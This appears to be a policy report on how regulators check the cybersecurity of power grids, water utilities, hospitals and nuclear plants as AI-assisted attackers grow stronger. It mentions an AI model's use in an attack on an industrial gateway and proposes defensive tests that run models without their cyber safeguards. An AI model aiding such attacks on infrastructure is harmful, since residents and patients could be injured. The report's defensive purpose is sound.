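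In an outcome-based assessment, the assessor judges whether the operator achieves a stated result, such as noticing an intruder before any damage is done. The operator chooses the method. The assessor may be a regulator, a consultant or, often, the operator's own staff, who commonly repeat the assessment every year. A pass means that this assessor found the evidence convincing, though another might not. As AI improves, last year's evidence may no longer be good enough, because a team that catches intruders within a day may be too slow for attackers using AI, even if it is fast enough for human attackers.

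Operators can have testers, usually outside specialists, try to break into their systems. If the testers reach the controls, the defences are inadequate, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not get through with the tools and time they had. EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo such tests on live systems at least every three years. Industrial plants are more cautious, because a tester's mistake could stop a pump. Zorz reports that only 14% of the security leaders in SANS's 2026 survey routinely ran technical tests on their industrial systems, such as safe simulated attacks.

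The results of a simulated attack go out of date quickly because they depend on the attackers' tools. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about six times as long after one year and about 200 times as long after three.

In a safety case, the operator makes a claim, explains the reasoning and attaches evidence. The claim might be that nobody could burst a particular vessel by taking over the plant's computers. The evidence would include the calculations used to size its relief valve, the valve's test records, and drawings showing that the valve has no network connection. A regulator or independent engineer then looks for gaps. British operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must review their safety reports at least every five years. Improvements in AI can quickly undermine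 a claim about how hard a network is to enter, without affecting one about a spring-loaded valve.

Acceptance of a safety case means that a critical reader found no serious flaw in it, which is weak evidence of safety if the reader did not look hard. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

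### Security levels based on the attacker

Many industrial operators use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing control systems. The IEC, which publishes the series, says the four security levels match countermeasures to the strength of the adversary. The definitions below draw on a presentation to an IEEE group on industrial networks and on Waterfall Security's *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*.

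| Level | Protects against | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | Low | General | Low |
| 2 | Deliberate misuse by simple means | Few | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate misuse by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate misuse by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to industrial control | High |

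An owner first chooses a target security level for each part of the plant. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of introductory notes on the standard, distinguish this target from the highest level a product can support and the level the installed system achieves. A controller capable of level 3 achieves much less if the owner keeps its factory password. The notes suggest level 2 as a baseline for most industry, but say energy, water and chemical sites typically need level 3.

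AI makes these definitions less reliable because they assume that an attacker's skills and means go together. PLCnext, a controller maker's guide, describes the level 2 attacker as any internet user with generic skills and no detailed knowledge of the plant. The Monterrey attacker would count as level 2 on skill, but Claude's work on the industrial gateway was closer to level 3, as was the models' work in the Booz Allen test that Townsend describes.

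Low motivation also limits an attacker less than it used to. An attacker with little motivation might once have given up after an evening, but can now have an AI agent keep trying all night for a few dollars.

The countermeasures still work, but an owner may set too low a target level. The owner of a small waterworks may choose level 2, expecting only amateurs to attack it, and then face amateurs with some level 3 abilities. A level 2 certificate would still be accurate, but it would no longer mean that the plant was safe from amateurs.

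Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World* describes a group of experts who compared four alternative definitions of security levels. Most agreed that the existing definitions needed revising, and they seemed to prefer one based on how far a measure reduces risk. That would make security levels more like safety integrity levels, but there would still be the problem that nobody knows how often attacks succeed.

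### The sectors compared

| Sector | Who checks | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grid, larger sites | NERC's regional bodies | Audit against rules | About every three years for the main operators |
| US grid, smaller sites | NERC's regional bodies | Audit against a shorter list of rules | Usually less often |
| US water, more than 3,300 people | The utility itself | Certificate that it has assessed its risks | Every five years |
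| US water, 3,300 people or fewer | Nobody, under federal law | None required | – |
| US hospitals | The federal health department, mostly after a breach | Records of risks and safeguards | No fixed interval |
| US nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Approved security plan and inspections | Regularly |
| UK essential services | Each sector's regulator | Assessment of outcomes | Set by the regulator |
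| EU essential services | National authorities | Audits, inspections and security scans | Set by each country |

### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes mandatory security standards for the American grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and oversees them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for a group of companies with 127 violations.

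The standards sort sites by how much damage their loss would do to the wider grid. Major control centres face the strictest rules, and power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more generally fall into the middle category. Smaller sites on the main grid have far fewer duties, such as limiting network access and having an incident plan. Since April 2026, they have also had to control suppliers' remote connections. The standards don't cover most local distribution, the lower-voltage network that reaches homes. The intruders who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout attacked regional companies that run this kind of network.

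This sorting works well when attackers hit one site at a time. Ten separately controlled plants of 200 megawatts each add up to 2,000 megawatts, but all ten can stay in the lowest category. If AI agents make it easy to attack many small plants at once, each plant's size becomes a poor guide to the danger.

The rules can also lag behind attackers. For the more important sites, NERC allows 35 days to evaluate a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. That leaves time to test the patch, but it also gives attackers time to use AI to work out the flaw from it. In January 2023 FERC ordered a new standard for detecting intruders inside control networks. It approved the standard in June 2025 and gave control centres until October 2028 to comply.

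In August 2026 the United States added a check on where grid equipment comes from. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-made equipment connected with certain countries if they pose an undue risk of sabotage. The secretary can also set conditions on equipment already installed, including ordering owners to isolate or remove it, after considering the effect on safety and reliability. The order covers programmable logic controllers and safety instrumented systems as well as batteries and transformers. The secretary has until 24 December to publish any rules needed to carry it out.

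Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* says that a 2020 order addressed the same risk, and that the new order differs mainly in which foreign actors it covers. St. John, writing for the news site Canary Media, warns that the new order's vague wording could leave the legal status of gigawatts of battery projects uncertain.

The order might keep out equipment with a backdoor, which a NERC audit could easily miss. It would not stop an attacker who steals the password to an American-made controller. Like the NERC standards, it does not cover local distribution.

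### Water

American water utilities mostly check themselves. Under a 2018 law, those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both, and repeat the process every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that the assessments and plans are voluntary for smaller systems, which make up 81% of community water systems but serve 7% of the customers.

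In July 2026, attackers stopped the well and treatment plant in Braham, a town too small to have been required to do an assessment. Plymouth was large enough to need one. Utilities in the smallest group covered by the requirement, which serve up to 49,999 people, had to recertify by 30 June, less than four weeks before the attacks.

A certificate does not show that the assessment was good, or even that it meets the law. In 2024 EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. The agency's inspector general examined 1,062 large systems that year and found critical or high-risk security flaws at 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people. The inspector general's figures are much better evidence of how exposed the utilities were, because they come from looking for weaknesses rather than checking paperwork.

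EPA tried to introduce outside checks in March 2023 by telling states to examine the security of operational technology during the inspections they already carry out every three years. Several states and industry groups challenged the requirement in court, arguing that EPA had exceeded its authority and skipped the proper procedure. EPA withdrew it in October.

The 2026 attacks revived the idea. *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a bill that would let EPA set security standards for water systems of different sizes, inspect a representative sample each year, and order corrections. It would also require publicly owned systems to report cyber incidents. The bill would authorise $300 million each for drinking water and wastewater. SecurityWeek describes the money as annual, but the summary gives no period.

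If EPA inspected 400 randomly chosen community water systems a year, it could estimate the national failure rate to within about five percentage points. But there are almost 49,500 such systems, so each would have less than a 1% chance of a visit that year, which would put little pressure on any one utility. If EPA spread the money evenly, each drinking water system would get about $6,000. That might pay for a technician to disconnect exposed controllers, but not for new controllers.

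Another proposal would copy the electricity model, with an independent body writing standards under EPA's oversight. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) supports a bill to create such a body. The Congressional Research Service points out that an attack on the transmission grid can affect several states, while an attack on a water system normally affects one community, although the largest systems serve millions. This weakens the argument for identical national rules, though poisoned water would be just as dangerous to the people who drink it.

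Other measures offer operators money or tools without imposing new duties. A wider water bill that cleared a Senate committee in July includes $25 million a year for a resilience programme that would cover security improvements, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). EPA has awarded $11.75 million to ten projects at midsize and large water systems to address extreme weather as well as cyberattacks. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a House bill for a $100 million pilot that would give infrastructure operators free access to frontier AI models.

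### Hospitals

The main federal security rule for American hospitals, issued under the HIPAA law, protects electronic patient records. It requires hospitals to assess risks to those records and plan for emergencies, but it defines emergency operation in terms of keeping the data secure, so a hospital could comply without showing that doctors would get blood results in time. The federal health department usually investigates after a breach or complaint, so many hospitals go years without an outside check.

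In January 2025, the department proposed much stricter rules that would require stronger logins, encryption, a list of equipment, yearly break-in tests, and written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. It estimated a first-year cost of about $9 billion. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has moved the expected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) cautions that the new date is only a projection. Hospitals remain under the existing rule in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

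Medical devices go through a separate check before sale. Since 2023, makers of new internet-capable devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the software inside. Approval shows that the maker designed the device with some care, but it does not cover how a hospital connects the device. Hospitals may also keep using older equipment that never went through this check.

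Hardly anyone seems to test whether hospitals can care for patients safely without computers. Hospitals must exercise their emergency plans twice a year to treat Medicare patients, but they can choose a fire or a flood as the emergency. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare for four weeks or longer without important technology. The American Hospital Association (2026) has also told its members about CI Fortify, CISA's initiative on isolation and recovery. This advice is useful, but neither body requires hospitals to time how long blood results take on paper, even though a delay of this kind contributed to the death in London.

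### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants face the strictest checks. In January 2003 a computer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and staff had an older analogue backup.

Under a 2009 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to provide "high assurance" that attackers could not compromise computers important to safety, security or emergency response. Each operator had to submit a security plan, which became a condition of its licence once the NRC approved it. Inspectors then checked whether the plant followed its plan. Many plants use one-way gateways to protect their most important systems. In 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, so some of these requirements may change.

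The nuclear regime is strong because its rule lists the functions whose loss could release radiation, and a plant that fails to protect them can lose its licence. It would be hard to copy elsewhere, partly because the United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power sites and more than 800 community water systems for each one. Nuclear operators also employ large security staffs and can have backup equipment that no waterworks could afford. A waterworks could still cheaply copy one part of the regime, by listing the few functions that must not fail.

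### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies more on outcomes. Its National Cyber Security Centre publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework, which sets out about 40 outcomes that an essential service should achieve, such as limiting the effect of an incident. The framework includes indicators to help an assessor judge whether the operator has achieved each one. Regulators decide which outcomes matter most in their sector and how to check them. Large NHS organisations in England now use a version of the framework for their yearly self-assessments.

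The framework can adapt to AI without a new law, because a regulator can expect faster detection under the same heading. Its weakness is that it can miss smaller operators. Britain's 2018 security regulations generally applied to electricity generators of at least two gigawatts and to water suppliers serving at least 200,000 people. The power plant that attackers shut down in 2026 would probably have been too small to be covered on its own.

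The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to close some of these gaps. It covers data centres, large providers of outside IT support, and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand. Regulators could also designate important suppliers, possibly including companies like Synnovis. Operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72.

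Britain also uses safety arguments for major chemical sites, whose operators must show that they have reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. *Cyber security in industry*, a presentation for the British engineering institution InstMC, explains that following the safety regulator's guidance on control-system security helps operators show this. An inspector can therefore ask how a hacker might cause a toxic release, and expect the answer to cover physical equipment such as valves as well as network defences such as firewalls.

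The EU's NIS2 directive sets minimum duties, such as incident handling, backups and supplier security, and makes senior managers responsible for approving the measures. Authorities can inspect essential operators at any time, but generally wait for evidence of a problem before examining the rest. Fines for essential operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries had to adopt the directive by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so.

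NIS2 also mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, unless a government chooses to include them. Some of the small Polish waterworks that pro-Russian groups broke into may be below that limit. The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of digital products, so even an exempt town should eventually be able to buy safer controllers. Most of these duties begin in December 2027, and equipment already installed may stay in use for another decade. iTeh's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would link the IEC 62443 requirements for components to the Act.

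### What an upgrade is worth

Few estimates compare the cost of meeting a standard with the damage it might prevent. Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) reports one by Centrii, which sells cyber-risk assessments to energy businesses. Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries on the Texas grid up to IEC 62443 level 2 would cost $0.8–2.8 billion. In its model, a coordinated attack on about 1,500 of them, or 5.4%, could destabilise the grid and cause $12–65 billion in damage.

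If the upgrade were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worth buying whenever

chance of the attack > cost of the upgrade ÷ damage from the attack

An upgrade would justify its cost if the chance of a major attack exceeded 1.2%, assuming the cheapest upgrade and the worst damage, or 23%, assuming the most expensive upgrade and the least damage. Centrii estimates a 92% chance of a major attack on grid batteries within five years, which would easily justify the cost.

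That probability is hard to believe. It is equivalent to about 40% a year, but no publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout through grid batteries. Centrii also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

A deeper problem is that level 2, by definition, protects against people with few resources, general skills and little motivation. Someone who coordinates an attack on 1,500 batteries has more of all three, or uses AI to make up for some of what they lack. If level 2 stopped only one such attack in ten, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 12% for the upgrade to pay for itself in the favourable case. In the unfavourable case, it would not pay for itself even if the attack were certain.

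The estimate does show that basic security is cheap compared with a large blackout. The upgrade would cost roughly $29,000–$101,000 per unit across the fleet of about 28,000 units implied by Centrii's figures. But the model measures economic damage and leaves out deaths. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, which caused long blackouts. An upgrade aimed at saving lives might start with batteries and backup power for hospitals and heated shelters, even if those sites contributed little to the economic damage.

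### Binding rules and small utilities

The case for binding rules is that utilities have had good free advice for years and many have not followed it. In *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026), Michael Garcia, a former CISA official who now lobbies on cybersecurity, says the weaknesses behind the July attacks involved basic controls known for decades. Competition does little to improve security, because residents cannot switch to a more secure water utility. When a utility saves money on security, much of the resulting harm can fall on its customers.

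A rule without enforcement may change little. The White House required federal agencies to list their connected industrial and similar devices by September 2024, but only seven of 22 had fully complied, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, therefore wants CISA to issue a binding directive. Federal agencies have far more staff than a small town, so their failure suggests that a lack of capacity is not the only problem.

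Limited capacity is a serious problem for small utilities, though. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026) that some rural utilities serving military bases have one person working on IT. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water policy, told Willson that utilities needed more resources and often did not know what to ask for. If a new rule required 80 hours of paperwork and a town's only operator could spare four hours a week for security, the paperwork would take 20 weeks. Taking exposed controllers off the internet might take only two days.

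Centrella (2026) argues in *America's Water Systems Are Becoming a Front Line in Cyber Conflict* that another checklist will not help, because a utility can complete an assessment today and become exposed tomorrow when a supplier's password leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that if regulators collect every utility's assessment, attackers could use those files as a guide.

These objections are much stronger against detailed documentation than against a short list of compulsory fixes. A rule could forbid internet-exposed controllers and factory passwords, fund the visits needed to comply, and apply fuller standards only to larger utilities. A state agency could scan the internet for exposed equipment every week, with no forms for utilities to fill in. The scans would miss some devices, since a controller connected through a mobile network may be hard to trace to its owner, but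 they would still have caught more of July's targets than a certificate renewed every five years.

The OT Cyber Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026, after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic security, AI-enabled defence of industrial systems, and keeping services going during disruption. The IT Nerd reports that they include stronger design requirements for manufacturers, protection for old equipment that cannot be patched, and better funding for poorer operators.

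The coalition's founders sell industrial security products, so they would benefit from much of what it proposes. But it is still sensible to put some of the duty on manufacturers. If a manufacturer ships controllers without a shared factory password, thousands of small towns don't each have to change it themselves.

### Checks aimed at preventing deaths

A regulator concerned mainly with deaths could start by listing the outcomes an operator must prevent. For a waterworks, these might include a toxic dose of a treatment chemical, untreated water reaching homes, and loss of supply to a hospital. For the hospital, they might include staff not noticing that a patient is getting worse. The operator would then have to show what prevents each outcome if an attacker controls every networked computer. Idaho National Laboratory's method already works backwards from such outcomes, but most of the sector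 rules do not require it.

A small waterworks might need a plan of only a few pages. The plan could show that the dosing pump is too small to deliver a dangerous amount of a chemical, and that someone tests the water with equipment that does not depend on the control system. The regulator could inspect such plans on site, which would avoid creating a central record of waterworks' weaknesses.

Larger operators' tests should include attackers who use AI. Testers could run a strong model many times against a replica of the plant's network while the operator's security team tries to stop it. If the model fails in all ten of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. It would have to fail 59 times in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 59 runs would cost about $10,000. Building the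 replica and paying the defenders would cost much more.

The testers would need a model without its usual cyber safeguards, or the result might reflect the model's refusals more than the plant's defences. They should also start some runs inside the control network to test whether the physical protections hold after everything else has failed, which the published tests do not show. A much more capable model would make the results obsolete, so a fixed three-year cycle would be too slow.

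Operators need a physical trial to check that they can run a site safely by hand. Zorz reports that 27% of all survey respondents expect to restore their most important facility within a day. The figure is 46% among organisations that test their resilience plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in their recovery planning. The gap does not prove that testing helps, because these are expectations and better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster. A timed trial would give better evidence. For example, a waterworks could run one pump site by hand for a full shift while measuring pressure and water quality, then extend the trial to a weekend.

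Hospitals would have to be more careful, because practising without computers could delay treatment. They could begin with one ward on a quiet day, keep the computers available in the next room, and record how long staff take to get a blood result or notice an alarm. The trial should include night staff and recent recruits, who may never have used paper charts.
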